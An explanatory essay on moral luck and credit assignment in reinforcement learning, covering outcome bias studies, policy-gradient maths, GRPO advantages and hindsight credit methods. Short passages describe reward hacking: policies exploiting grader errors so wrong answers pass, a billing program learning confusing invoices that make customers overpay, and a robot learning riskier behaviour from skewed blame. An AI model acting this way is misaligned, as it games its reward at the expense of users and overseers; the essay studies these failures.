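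It is hard to decide how much luck to discount when judging an agent. Looking only at the decision does not remove luck, because, as Feinberg pointed out, a coughing fit can interfere with a decision just as easily as something can deflect a bullet. Nagel argues that if we keep subtracting everything a person doesn't control, eventually nothing remains to praise or blame, and he believes that in a sense the problem has no solution. This is a serious objection to a general theory of moral responsibility, but it matters less for someone who only wants to know whether a decision was good. An employer can calculate the ex ante value of a decision without working out whether the employee deserves credit for being sensible.

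On a third view, results matter only as evidence of what someone intended or how careful they were. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe people making this "backwards inference" from an outcome to the agent's mind. The inference can be reasonable, as it was for the nurses judging the colleague who left the bed rail down. But it can't account for every case of moral luck. The parent on the stairs already knows how careless they were, so finding the baby alive or dead gives them no further evidence of their carelessness. The outcome also adds no evidence when a story specifies that two drivers were equally drunk and inattentive.

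The remaining possibility is that results change what people owe rather than how good their decisions were. Elinor may reasonably expect Marianne to pay for the stolen electronics, even if Marianne would have been just as careless had nothing been stolen. Similarly, someone who finds a lost dog by chance can claim the promised reward. This explains many of our reactions, because repair and payment depend on what happened. It does not explain why courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, since extra years in prison repair nothing. A reward owed for a lucky result is also a poor guide to whom to trust with the next decision.

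### Judging the unlucky alone or beside the lucky

Philosophers have often assumed that most people, even after careful thought, blame an unlucky agent more than a lucky one. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested this with a version of Nagel's bath example. Two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son standing beside a full bath for five minutes while they answer the phone. Anna returns to find her son dead in the water, while Beth's son is still standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 participants each read about only one of the mothers. In another, 95 participants read about both and rated them one after the other.

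The table gives the difference between the ratings of the two mothers as Cohen's d, and the share of participants in the second experiment who gave both mothers the same rating.

| Judgment | Difference when judged separately | Difference when judged together | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How much blame she deserves | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
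| How permissible the action was | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The differences in permissibility were not statistically significant. Seeing both cases together reduced the effect of the result on the other judgments, and most people said the mothers were equally to blame. Punishment was the exception. When Kneer and Machery asked a further group directly whether the mothers deserved the same punishment, only 52% agreed.

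Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of resultant moral luck does not arise, because most people don't share the reaction that supposedly creates it. This conclusion is too strong. Rating the mothers together may help people apply their principles, but it may also make them want to look consistent. A philosopher who believes that results affect blame could also hold that most people are wrong. Still, the experiment removes a common argument for that belief, that everyone finds it obvious. Kneer and Machery observe that in ordinary life people seldom compare an actual case with one that turned out differently. As a remedy, a judge could deliberately imagine the same action with the opposite result.

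In another experiment, with 566 participants, Kneer and Machery looked for the cause of the difference. People who read about only one mother thought an accident had been more likely in Anna's case, with an average estimate of 59%, compared with 47% in Beth's. They were also more inclined to say that Anna should have known the risk was high, though they did not think she actually knew or believed more about the danger than Beth did. In the statistical analysis, the difference in estimated probability explained the difference in perceived negligence, which partly explained the harsher ratings of wrongness and punishment.

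Hindsight bias would produce this pattern. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) followed up with ten experiments on hindsight bias as the cause of such effects, registering their plans in advance. But a higher estimate of the risk isn't always biased. The story doesn't give the risk of leaving a child by a bath for five minutes, so a death is some evidence that the risk was high. The death can't show that Anna had more reason than Beth to expect an accident, because both mothers knew the same things, and negligence depends on what someone should have known at the time. Hindsight bias also can't fully explain the bypass ratings, since those subjects knew the odds.

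### Punishing an accidental roll

*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) separates intentions from results more clearly, using a game with real money. One player divides $10 with another by choosing one of three dice to roll. The selfish die gives the first player all the money on four of its six sides, splits it equally on the fifth and gives everything to the second player on the sixth. Of the other two dice, one usually splits the money equally and the other usually favors the second player, but any die can produce any of the three results. The choice of die therefore shows what the first player intended, even when the roll produces something else.

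The second player could then add up to $9 to the first player's earnings or take up to $9 away, at no cost. Before learning what had happened, second players chose a response to each of the nine combinations of die and result. Of the 30 people in this role, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and none responded only to the choice of die. The other five gave $9 every time.

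On average, a selfish result reduced the response by $4.29 compared with an equal split, while choosing the selfish die reduced it by $1.47. Some of the $4.29 may reflect a wish to even out the money rather than to punish. Cushman and colleagues therefore had another group play with a single die on which all three results were equally likely, so the first player had no choice to make. A selfish result still reduced the response by $2.17. About half of the $4.29 therefore seems to be a reaction to the unequal split, and the rest a penalty for causing it by accident.

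In this game, people held others responsible for bad luck more readily than they credited them for good luck or even for good intentions. An accidentally generous result raised the response by $2.54, and a generous result raised it by $2.53 when the first player had no choice. So people seem to have been sharing a windfall rather than crediting the first player for it. Choosing the generous die had no significant effect on the response.

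### Is punishing accidents a way of teaching?

Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that punishing accidents might be useful because it teaches people when to "watch out". He and the psychologist Justin Martin have developed this idea into an account of why punishment depends on luck. They argue that punishment exists to change other people's behavior, and that an accident is a good occasion for a lesson because the person could have avoided it by acting differently. When people choose whom to work with, they are instead looking for someone who will behave well in future, and intentions predict that better than accidents do.

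Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, tested the difference with a similar dice game. Some players could reward or punish their partner after the roll, and others could decide whether to keep the partner for another round. *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a Harvard dissertation, reports that accidental results affected punishment but had almost no effect on the choice of partner. This supports the teaching account, but it may not hold for judgments of skill, because luck did affect whom people chose in the card-drawing and goalpost studies. A partner's openly chosen die shows whether the partner is selfish, but people may rely more on results when judging competence.

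The teaching account also predicts less punishment for people who could not have acted differently, since punishing them would teach them little. Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, tested this with 731 participants. In one of their stories, a doctor treats a patient with hearing problems. Option A offers a 66% chance of full recovery and option B a 33% chance, but the doctor has a selfish reason to choose B because he could publish a prestigious paper if the treatment fails. In one version, the doctor chooses A anyway. In the other, the patient is allergic to the medicine needed for B, so the doctor has to use A. When A failed, participants thought that the doctor who had freely chosen it deserved more punishment than the doctor who had no alternative, but also had better character.

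Martin and Cushman explain this by causal responsibility, because a doctor with a choice seems to have played a larger part in the result. The prediction was correct, but the finding also exposes a weakness in the idea that such punishment teaches well. The doctor had picked the best available treatment despite a temptation to pick the worse one, B, so a penalty could only teach this doctor to pick B next time. In Brownback and Kuhn's die game, punishment after full effort tended to backfire in the same way.

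Punishment might do less damage if people understand the reason for it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people treat punishment as communication. People expect a punishment that carries a message to work as well as one that imposes a loss, even if the message is all the recipient gets. A doctor could then take criticism after a failed treatment as advice to check for allergies, for example, rather than to avoid option A. But if the message is what changes behavior, the critic could explain the risk directly, without making the penalty depend on whether the patient recovered.

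Gibson (2026) argues that accounts based on controlling a partner's behavior overlook how sensitive even the earliest forms of moral responsibility judgment are to intentions. Nobes and colleagues (2023) point out that most studies vary intention and outcome but not negligence. If participants think that someone who caused an accident must have been careless, they may be punishing the carelessness rather than teaching a lesson because harm occurred. Even a correct account of why people punish accidents wouldn't show that the punishment is deserved. Cushman himself suggested to the Harvard Gazette that it might be fairer to focus on intent.

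### When results are good enough

Whether rewarding results teaches the right lesson depends on the task. In *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, Tomasik (2013) writes as a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by the good or harm they can be expected to do. He sees praise and blame as tools for improving future actions, so he thinks they should be assigned in whatever way improves those actions most.

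His main example is Mariko, whose family lives by fishing. She can't stop them from killing fish, but she volunteers to do it herself by quickly destroying the brain, a method called ikejime, so that the fish do not suffocate. She misses the brain 1% of the time, and the fish may then suffer more than if she had left it alone. Tomasik gives suffocation a value of 0, a successful killing +1 and a failed one −1. The expected value of Mariko's method is therefore

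0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

Should anyone blame her for the failures? Tomasik imagines her learning by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate Q of the value of each action. Leaving aside later rewards, the estimate changes after each result r as follows:

new Q = Q + α × (r − Q)

The learning rate α determines how much one result counts. After enough fish, Q for ikejime will stay close to 0.98. If α is 0.1, a failure reduces it from 0.98 to about 0.78, still far above the 0 for suffocation, so Mariko keeps using ikejime. Rewarding every success and blaming every failure does no harm here, because the failures are too rare to change her mind, and nobody needs to examine her intentions.

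Tomasik contrasts this with tossing a fair coin, where heads condemns one more chicken to life on a factory farm and tails spares two. Each toss prevents half a chicken's suffering on average, so it is right to keep tossing. Because the odds are already known, the person tossing learns nothing from a run of heads and can only be discouraged by it. They may give up if harming one chicken upsets them more than saving two pleases them. Praising the decision to toss, instead of the result, would help them continue.

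Results are an even worse guide when a situation happens only once. Tomasik cites Noam Chomsky's argument that the leaders who brought about the Cuban Missile Crisis should not escape blame just because nuclear war didn't follow. Nobody can repeat the crisis many times to see how often their decisions would have led to war.

Tomasik therefore recommends judging an action by its results when it is small and frequent and mistakes do little harm, and by its ex ante value when prior knowledge is strong, trials will be few or failure would be disastrous. For the many cases in between, he suggests starting with an estimate based on existing knowledge and using a small learning rate, so that it takes a lot of new evidence to change the estimate. A risk of judging by ex ante value is that people can adjust their beliefs about the odds to excuse what they wanted to do, whereas results are harder to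 manipulate.

Many trials are not enough if another person affects the results. Suppose that Mariko's brother immediately kills every fish she misses, so that her failures cause no extra suffering. Her estimate will rise towards 1, which is accurate when they fish together but too high when she fishes alone.

### Blaming a robot for harm

Tomasik's argument also requires the rewards to match the real value of the results, and people may not provide such rewards when they judge machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 participants a story about Jarvis, who uses a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Many people became seriously ill if the season was dry, but nobody suffered if rain diluted the fertilizer.

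Participants blamed the robot less when people became ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this an inverse outcome effect. For the human and the company, harm increased blame if Jarvis had not known about the pollution. People may blame the robot less after serious harm because they look for a human who is really responsible. When nothing bad happens, they have less need to find one and may blame the robot so that it behaves better in future.

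The evidence that people blame a robot less when it causes harm is weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), and both figures come from a single story. There is stronger evidence that results affected blame differently for robots than for humans and companies (p < 0.001). If people do blame robots less after harm, a robot that learned from its human colleagues' blame would receive a milder penalty for poisoning the water than for taking the same risk without causing harm. Stuart and Kneer warn that such a robot could learn to prefer situations in which it knowingly runs a higher risk of harming people.

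## Does luck average out when a machine learns from results?

Luck averages out if it helps every available action equally and the machine keeps trying all of them for long enough. Training may end too soon, and a policy that stops trying an action after a few unlucky results may never correct the mistake. Other people's mistakes often help one action more than another, and longer training then makes the policy depend more on those mistakes.

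### How a result changes the policy

AlphaGo's training rule multiplied the result of a game by the direction that made each move more probable. This is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the expected return. To see why multiplying by results has this effect, take a single situation s in which the policy chooses action a with probability π(a | s). If q(a) is the average return after action a, the expected return J is

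J = Σ π(a | s) × q(a)

where the sum covers all available actions. Let θ be one of the network's weights. Changing θ changes the probabilities of the actions but not what each action is worth, so

∂J/∂θ = Σ q(a) × ∂π(a | s)/∂θ

The trainer doesn't know q(a) and sees only the results of the actions that the policy happens to choose. The solution is to use the derivative of a logarithm, which gives ∂π/∂θ = π × ∂ log π/∂θ. Substituting this into the sum gives

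∂J/∂θ = Σ π(a | s) × q(a) × ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ

Each term is now weighted by the probability of its action, so the sum is an average over the policy's own choices. The trainer can let the policy act, observe the return R and multiply it by ∂ log π/∂θ. One product may point in the wrong direction, but the average of many products points in the right direction.

Trainers usually subtract a baseline b from the return first. The full update is

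change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ

where α is the learning rate. An action that does better than the baseline becomes more probable, and one that does worse becomes less probable. As long as b doesn't depend on the chosen action, subtracting it has no effect on the average update:

Σ π(a | s) × b × ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ = b × ∂(Σ π(a | s))/∂θ = b × ∂(1)/∂θ = 0

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1.

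In a longer run, the trainer applies this update to every action, using the return that followed it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is right on average but can take a lot of experience to separate the actions that mattered from those that didn't.

### Why independent luck cancels

Suppose that the return is R = q(a) + ε, where ε is luck. In a given situation, ε has the same average m whichever action the policy chooses. Its average contribution to the update is then

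Σ π(a | s) × m × ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ = m × 0 = 0

This is the same calculation as for the baseline, with m in place of b. If a games website gave players random bonus points after each game, some blunders would earn a large bonus, but good moves would earn one just as often. Luck cancels as long as its average is the same for every action, even if it varies much more for a risky action than for a safe one.

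Luck does make each update less reliable, though. If ε is independent of the action and has a variance of σ², it adds

σ² × average of (∂ log π/∂θ)²

to the variance of the update. To see how much this matters, suppose a program chooses equally often between option A, which wins 60% of the time, and option B, which wins 50%. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the baseline is 0.55. A single weight θ controls the choice, and ∂ log π/∂θ is +0.5 when the program chooses A and −0.5 when it chooses B. Leaving out the learning rate, the average change in θ per trial is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.025 in favor of A. The standard deviation of a single change is about 0.25, ten times as large.

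Over n trials with the policy held fixed, the useful part of the total grows in proportion to n and the random part in proportion to √n. The two are about the same size after 100 trials, and after 10,000 the useful part is ten times the size of the random part. Without the baseline, the variance would be more than twice as high. Mesnard and colleagues reduce it further by letting the baseline also use information from later in the run that the action did not affect.

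### What a few trials can show

With very few trials, luck often decides which option looks better. If A wins 60% of the time and B wins 50%, and the program tries each once, B looks better with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A looks better with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and they tie half the time.

| Trials of each option | A has more wins | Tie | B has more wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
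| 10 | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 91% | 2% | 7% |

B is more likely to come out ahead after ten trials than after one, because ties become rarer. That doesn't make ten trials worse, because a program that broke ties by tossing a coin would pick B 45% of the time after one trial, 33% after ten and 8% after a hundred.

The damage lasts if the program then stops exploring. Suppose A loses its only trial, B wins its only trial, and the program plays only B from then on. Its estimate for B will settle at the correct 50%, but its estimate for A will stay at zero because it never tries A again.

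Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. Learners who avoid whatever has gone badly don't discover that they were merely unlucky. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect appears even when learners cut back on an option instead of abandoning it. In one example, the payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

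Bad luck gets diluted less than good luck because a lucky action gets more trials. If the first two samples of an action with an expected value of 0 average +1, ten more samples bring the average down to 2/12, or about 0.17, on average. If the first two average −1, a single extra sample brings it only to −2/3 on average. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows, but until then undeserved blame tends to last longer than undeserved credit.

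Denrell also proves that the bias reverses if good early results lead to fewer trials. A developer who stops testing a program once it passes a few tests will therefore tend to overrate it.

### Settling on the wrong action

Policy-gradient learners choose what to try next, so early luck can affect all their later experience. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this can lead a learner to settle on the worse action even when the rewards involve no luck. In their problem, one action always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes after improbable actions, and set the baseline to −1. They did 100 runs at each of three learning rates, and the share that settled on the action with no reward rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

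The baseline caused the problem. With b = −1, a reward of 0 counts as +1, so the bad action became more probable each time the policy chose it, and the policy then chose it more often. The only luck involved was in which action the policy picked early on. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented the problem, because the bad action would then have lost probability each time the policy chose it.

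A baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged but can still determine where a policy ends up. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's own expected reward can make the natural policy gradient reach the best policy. It also reports earlier evidence that keeping a policy from committing too early may matter more than reducing variance. Chung and colleagues prove that the best policy can also be reached by keeping the probability of every action high enough at each step.

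The ordinary policy gradient is safer. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, for a single repeated choice in which no two actions have the same average reward, it reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The reason is visible in the update. When a policy chooses action a, the update to that action's own weight is

α × (1 − π(a | s)) × R

As the probability of action a approaches 1, the factor in brackets approaches 0, so the policy commits slowly enough to keep trying at least one other action. However, this guarantee assumes an unlimited number of trials and unchanging rewards. A policy that has nearly abandoned the best action may not recover before training ends.

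### Picking the winners

Choosing the highest scorer from a large group creates another bias towards luck. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally good programs, each of which wins half its games in the long run. After each program has played 100 games, the best record will be about 62 wins on average. The program with that record will probably win about 50 of its next 100 games, although the developer may think it is exceptional.

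When some programs' scores vary more than others', picking the top score can favor programs that are worse on average. Imagine 100 steady programs that average 60 points with a standard deviation of 5, and 100 erratic ones that average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best steady program will score about 73 and the best erratic one about 100. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by James March with the same result. As the number of competitors grows, the one with the most variable performance becomes more likely to win, whatever its average.

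The top performers can be worse than those just below them if early success brings further success. *A normative theory of luck* cites an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no better than position 40 to 45 with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next position. In music, popularity brings more popularity, so this result doesn't mean that the best-scoring program is usually worse than the runner-up. But in a simple model of repeated selection without such feedback (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017), the average skill of the survivors may still rise at first and eventually fall.

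Testing the winning program again on new games removes the luck that helped it win. But if the new games have the same opponents, the test will not reveal that the program depends on weak opponents.

### A trap that works in training

A program might have to choose between a sound move and a trap. The sound move wins 60% of games. The trap wins if the opponent makes a mistake and loses otherwise, so its win rate equals the opponent's error rate, e.

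If the training opponents make the mistake 70% of the time, the trap wins 70% of games and is the better move. Let p be the probability that the policy plays the trap, and let a single weight θ control that probability as before. With 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average change in θ is

α × p × (1 − p) × (e − 0.6)

When e is 0.7, this is positive, so training makes the trap more common. More data strengthens this effect. The trap has about a 92% chance of having more wins after 100 trials of each move, and a chance above 99.99% after 1,000 trials of each.

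As with the undefended queen, the lesson is correct for these opponents. But if the program later plays opponents who make the mistake only 20% of the time, the trap will win 20% of games, while the sound move would still win 60%. The two moves are equally good when the error rate is 60%.

Further training against the careful opponents would reverse the preference, but slowly at first. If the policy plays the trap 99% of the time, p × (1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when p is 50%. The correction therefore starts out about 25 times slower than it would if the policy played both moves equally often.

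A mixture of opponents would help if enough of them were careful. Suppose a fraction c of the training games are against careful opponents, who err 20% of the time, and the rest are against careless ones, who err 70% of the time. The average error rate is 0.7 − 0.5c, which falls below 60% only when c is more than a fifth. If one opponent in ten were careful, the average would be 65%, and the policy would still learn to prefer the trap. If the program can tell the two kinds of opponent apart, it can do better than either fixed choice by setting the trap only for the careless ones.

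### When another's mistakes do not average out

The trap escapes the cancellation proof because the opponent's mistake benefits one move and not the other. More generally, let e(a) be the probability that someone makes a mistake after the agent takes action a, and g(a) the average amount that the agent gains from the mistake. The mistake then adds

e(a) × g(a)

to the average return of that action. It cancels out of the comparison only if this product is the same for every action. For the trap it is 0.7 × 1, and the 60% for the sound move doesn't depend on this mistake at all.

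Mistakes unrelated to the agent's choice usually do little harm. Suppose opponents lose their internet connection and forfeit 10% of games, whatever the agent does. An option that would win 60% of games now wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%, and one that would win 50% now wins 55%. The weaker option gains slightly more because more of the forfeited games would otherwise have been losses. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to nine, but the better option stays ahead.

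An agent can also provoke the mistake, so that e(a) depends on the action. Suppose a billing program earns a reward for the money it collects. Customers pay the right amount when the invoice is clear, but when it is confusing, one in five pays a $50 charge twice, which raises the average payment by $10. Training will therefore move the program towards sending confusing invoices.

Whether this counts as an error in the reward depends on what the designer wants. The designer of a poker program may be glad that it provokes bad calls, and if its opponents keep making them, the program has learned something useful. The company that sends the invoices presumably doesn't want to profit from customers' confusion, even if the confusion never goes away. The $10 is real income, but it is a bad reason to prefer one invoice to another, and running more trials can't fix that.

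A change in other people's behavior is a problem even if the designer is happy to profit from their mistakes. Customers may start checking their bills, and opponents may learn to recognize the trap. The best action remains the best if the change affects all actions equally, but when it affects some more than others, as it does with the trap, the policy's ranking of its actions can become wrong even though the policy hasn't changed.

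Research on language models supports the distinction between random and exploitable mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. They found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to exploit to get wrong answers accepted can make training stall or collapse.

### Being rewarded for beating worse answers

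An answer can also benefit from mistakes in the model's other attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which later helped to train DeepSeek-R1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, a grader scores them, and the trainer calculates the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

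Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets this same advantage when the reward depends only on the result.

Suppose that four answers score 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 out of 1. Their mean is 0.15, so the best answer is 0.15 above it and the others are 0.05 below. The standard deviation is

√((0.15² + 3 × 0.05²) / 4) ≈ 0.087

The best answer gets an advantage of 0.15 / 0.087, or about +1.73, and the others each get about −0.58. Some programs divide by 3 instead of 4 inside the square root, which changes these advantages to +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.

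An answer that scores only 0.3 is therefore strongly reinforced. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages, and so would 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The calculation removes the absolute level of the scores, so a poor answer that beats three worse ones is treated the same as a perfect answer that beats three failures.

The ranking is still correct, because subtracting the same mean from every score and dividing by the same positive number doesn't change their order. It also makes sense to reinforce the best of four poor answers, since a model that writes more answers worth 0.3 and fewer worth 0.1 is improving. *RLP* (2025) gives a similar example in which all four rewards are negative, so a positive advantage means only that one attempt is "less harmful than its peers".

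The advantage also changes as the model improves. If the other three answers later score 0.5 each, an answer that scores 0.3 gets −1.73 instead of +1.73. An advantage of +1.73 is therefore not evidence that an answer is good, and it would be a mistake to save every high-advantage answer as an example of a good solution.

However, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify luck. Scores of 0.101, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 also give the first answer +1.73, although the 0.001 difference may be only grading noise. If the noise affects all answers alike, each is equally likely to benefit, so the average effect is still zero, but the individual updates are much larger than the evidence justifies.

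The division also changes how much each question counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that questions with little variation in their scores, usually very easy or very hard ones, get extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact amount for large groups and right-or-wrong scores. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a small improvement on it has a weight of

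1 / √(p × (1 − p))

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, this division multiplies the difference by about 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and by about 10 for one it gets right 1% of the time. Rare successes on hard questions therefore have a large influence, and some of them may be lucky guesses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes this extra weight by leaving out the division.

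Small groups also distort the baseline. When every answer to a question gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the groups that remain. Suppose a model solves a question 10% of the time and writes eight answers. A group can contribute only if it contains at least one correct answer, so its average is at least 12.5%, and the expected average is about 17.6%. The baseline in these groups is therefore too high, and correct answers to hard questions get too little credit.

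This bias is less serious than it sounds. A group with identical scores would have added nothing to the update, so leaving it out can't by itself turn the average update for that question in the wrong direction. The sizes of the updates seem to matter, though, since Yang and colleagues improved results on five sets of mathematics problems by adjusting those sizes.

Luck also has few chances to average out on hard questions. In a training experiment with groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that one class of hard questions produced a usable update an average of 2.14 times per run, compared with 5.26 times for easy questions. Similar questions can make up for some of this because they train the same network, but luck on any particular hard question may never cancel out.

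### Training on coin tosses

Purely random rewards directly test the cancellation proof. If a coin toss decides whether each answer scores 1 or 0, no answer deserves more credit than another, and the expected advantage is zero. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier experiments in which such rewards nevertheless produced striking gains on mathematics problems for Qwen-Math models. Other researchers suspected that these models had already seen the test problems and that training had merely brought out memorized solutions. Another group found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

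Chen and colleagues found gains in Llama and QwQ models too, so memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation. They traced part of the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The proof that luck cancels assumes that each update is proportional to the reward, and clipping breaks that assumption.

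According to their analysis, clipping gives the model no useful information about which answers are right, but it makes the policy more predictable by concentrating probability on fewer answers. That can help a model whose most likely answers are already good, though Chen and colleagues found that greater predictability alone doesn't guarantee better performance. Rewards that carry no information can therefore still change a policy, even though their credit averages out to zero.

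## How can an agent's contribution be separated from chance?

Averaging removes independent luck only after many runs. A trainer who can work out how much of a single result was luck can subtract that luck and learn from fewer runs. The methods differ in the knowledge of the world they require, and some can credit a bad decision for a lucky result.

### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf show that a return splits exactly into what the agent could expect at the start, the effects of its actions and the effects of chance. Let V(s) be the value of situation s, meaning the average return from there under the current policy. After each step, compare the reward and the new value with the old value:

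surprise = r + V(next s) − V(s)

If we add up the surprises over a whole run, every value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The value at the end is zero because nothing more can happen. What remains is

sum of surprises = G − V(first s)

where G is the return. Each surprise also has two parts, the action's advantage A and a remainder B, which compares the situation that followed with the average situation that could have followed:

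A = r + average V(next s) − V(s)

B = V(next s) − average V(next s)

Adding A and B gives the surprise, so

G = V(first s) + sum of A + sum of B

The A terms are skill and the B terms are luck. Pan and Schölkopf describe chance as an imaginary second agent, nature, which chooses the next situation after each of the real agent's actions. B is then nature's advantage. (These formulas leave out discounting.)

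Suppose a contestant can enter a good raffle, with a 60% chance of reaching a final, or a poor one, with a 20% chance. In the final, the contestant can take $40 or gamble on a 30% chance of $100, which is worth $30 on average. The contestant's policy is to pick each option half the time at both choices. The final is therefore worth $35 on average, the good raffle $21, the poor raffle $7 and the starting position $14.

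Now suppose the contestant enters the poor raffle, reaches the final, gambles and wins $100.

| Choice | Value before | Expected value after choosing | Value after the draw | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor raffle | 14 | 7 | 35 | −7 | +28 |
| Gamble | 35 | 30 | 100 | −5 | +70 |

The return is 14 − 12 + 98 = 100. Both choices were worse than the policy's average, so training on the skill terms would make both less likely, even though the run earned $100. A contestant who enters the good raffle and loses has a return of 14 + 7 − 21 = 0, so a sensible choice is still credited with +7 after a bad draw.

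A trainer usually has to estimate the values and odds that this calculation needs. Pan and Schölkopf fit V, A and B together so that their sum matches the observed returns as closely as possible. They require A to average zero over the policy's actions and B to average zero over the situations that can follow an action. The second requirement depends on the odds of each next situation, so they train a model of the environment to approximate those odds. If that model put the poor raffle's chance of reaching the final at 60%, the two raffles would look equally good and the −7 would be counted as luck.

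The luck term is especially important when an agent learns from runs produced by a different policy, such as an older version of itself. Pan and Schölkopf use MinAtar, a set of simplified video games, to illustrate that ignoring the difference between the policies can lead to worse results.

### Working backwards from what happened

Another approach starts from a later event and works out how much an earlier action had to do with it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare the probability that the policy chose action a in situation s with the same probability once we know that the run later reached situation y:

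ratio = P(a | s, later y) / π(a | s)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio also equals the probability of reaching y after action a divided by the probability of reaching y under the policy in general. A ratio of 1 means the action didn't change the probability of reaching y. Each later reward counts towards the action's advantage in proportion to (ratio − 1), so rewards the action didn't affect add nothing.

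In the raffle example, 40% of contestants reach the final, and a quarter of finalists entered the poor raffle. The ratio is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for the poor raffle and 1.5 for the good one. In the lucky run, the $100 counts as −$50 for the poor raffle and +$50 for the good one, although the contestant never entered the good one. Over many runs, the poor raffle's credit averages −0.5 × 0.4 × 35 = −7, which equals its advantage.

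Harutyunyan and colleagues also developed a version that works backwards from the total return instead of a later situation. They tested both versions on small problems, averaging 100 runs for each. In one problem, the first choice decided whether the last reward was +1 or −1, and the rewards in between were random. The version based on situations handled this noise best. The version based on returns had to learn how the noise was distributed, so it did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient. In another problem, the experimenters hid the situation that each action led to, and only the version based on returns beat the policy gradient.

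Both versions need a classifier that estimates how likely the agent is to have taken each action, given what happened later, but neither needs a full model of the world. Errors in these probabilities lead to errors in the credit. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning them efficiently from limited data as an open question.

### Credit for the reward, not the situation

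Even perfect hindsight probabilities can fail to remove luck. Suppose finalists keep their ticket stubs, and the description of the situation includes the stub's color. Stubs are red for the poor raffle and blue for the good one. A finalist with a red stub must have entered the poor raffle, so the ratio for that raffle is now 1 / 0.5 = 2. The lucky $100 counts as +$100 for the poor raffle and −$100 for the good one. The credit for the poor raffle still averages −7 over many runs, but a single lucky run now pushes the policy toward that raffle.

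Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, hindsight credit becomes the same as REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with no baseline. Detailed descriptions of a situation help an agent choose well, but they also make almost every earlier action look necessary for reaching that situation.

Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis or COCOA, measures an action's contribution to a rewarding outcome u:

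contribution = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

Here each probability is the chance that the outcome occurs at some later point. If the outcome can recur, the expected number of later occurrences is used instead. A contestant who enters the poor raffle wins $100 in 3% of runs, compared with 6% across all runs. The contribution is therefore 0.03 / 0.06 − 1 = −0.5, whatever color the stub is.

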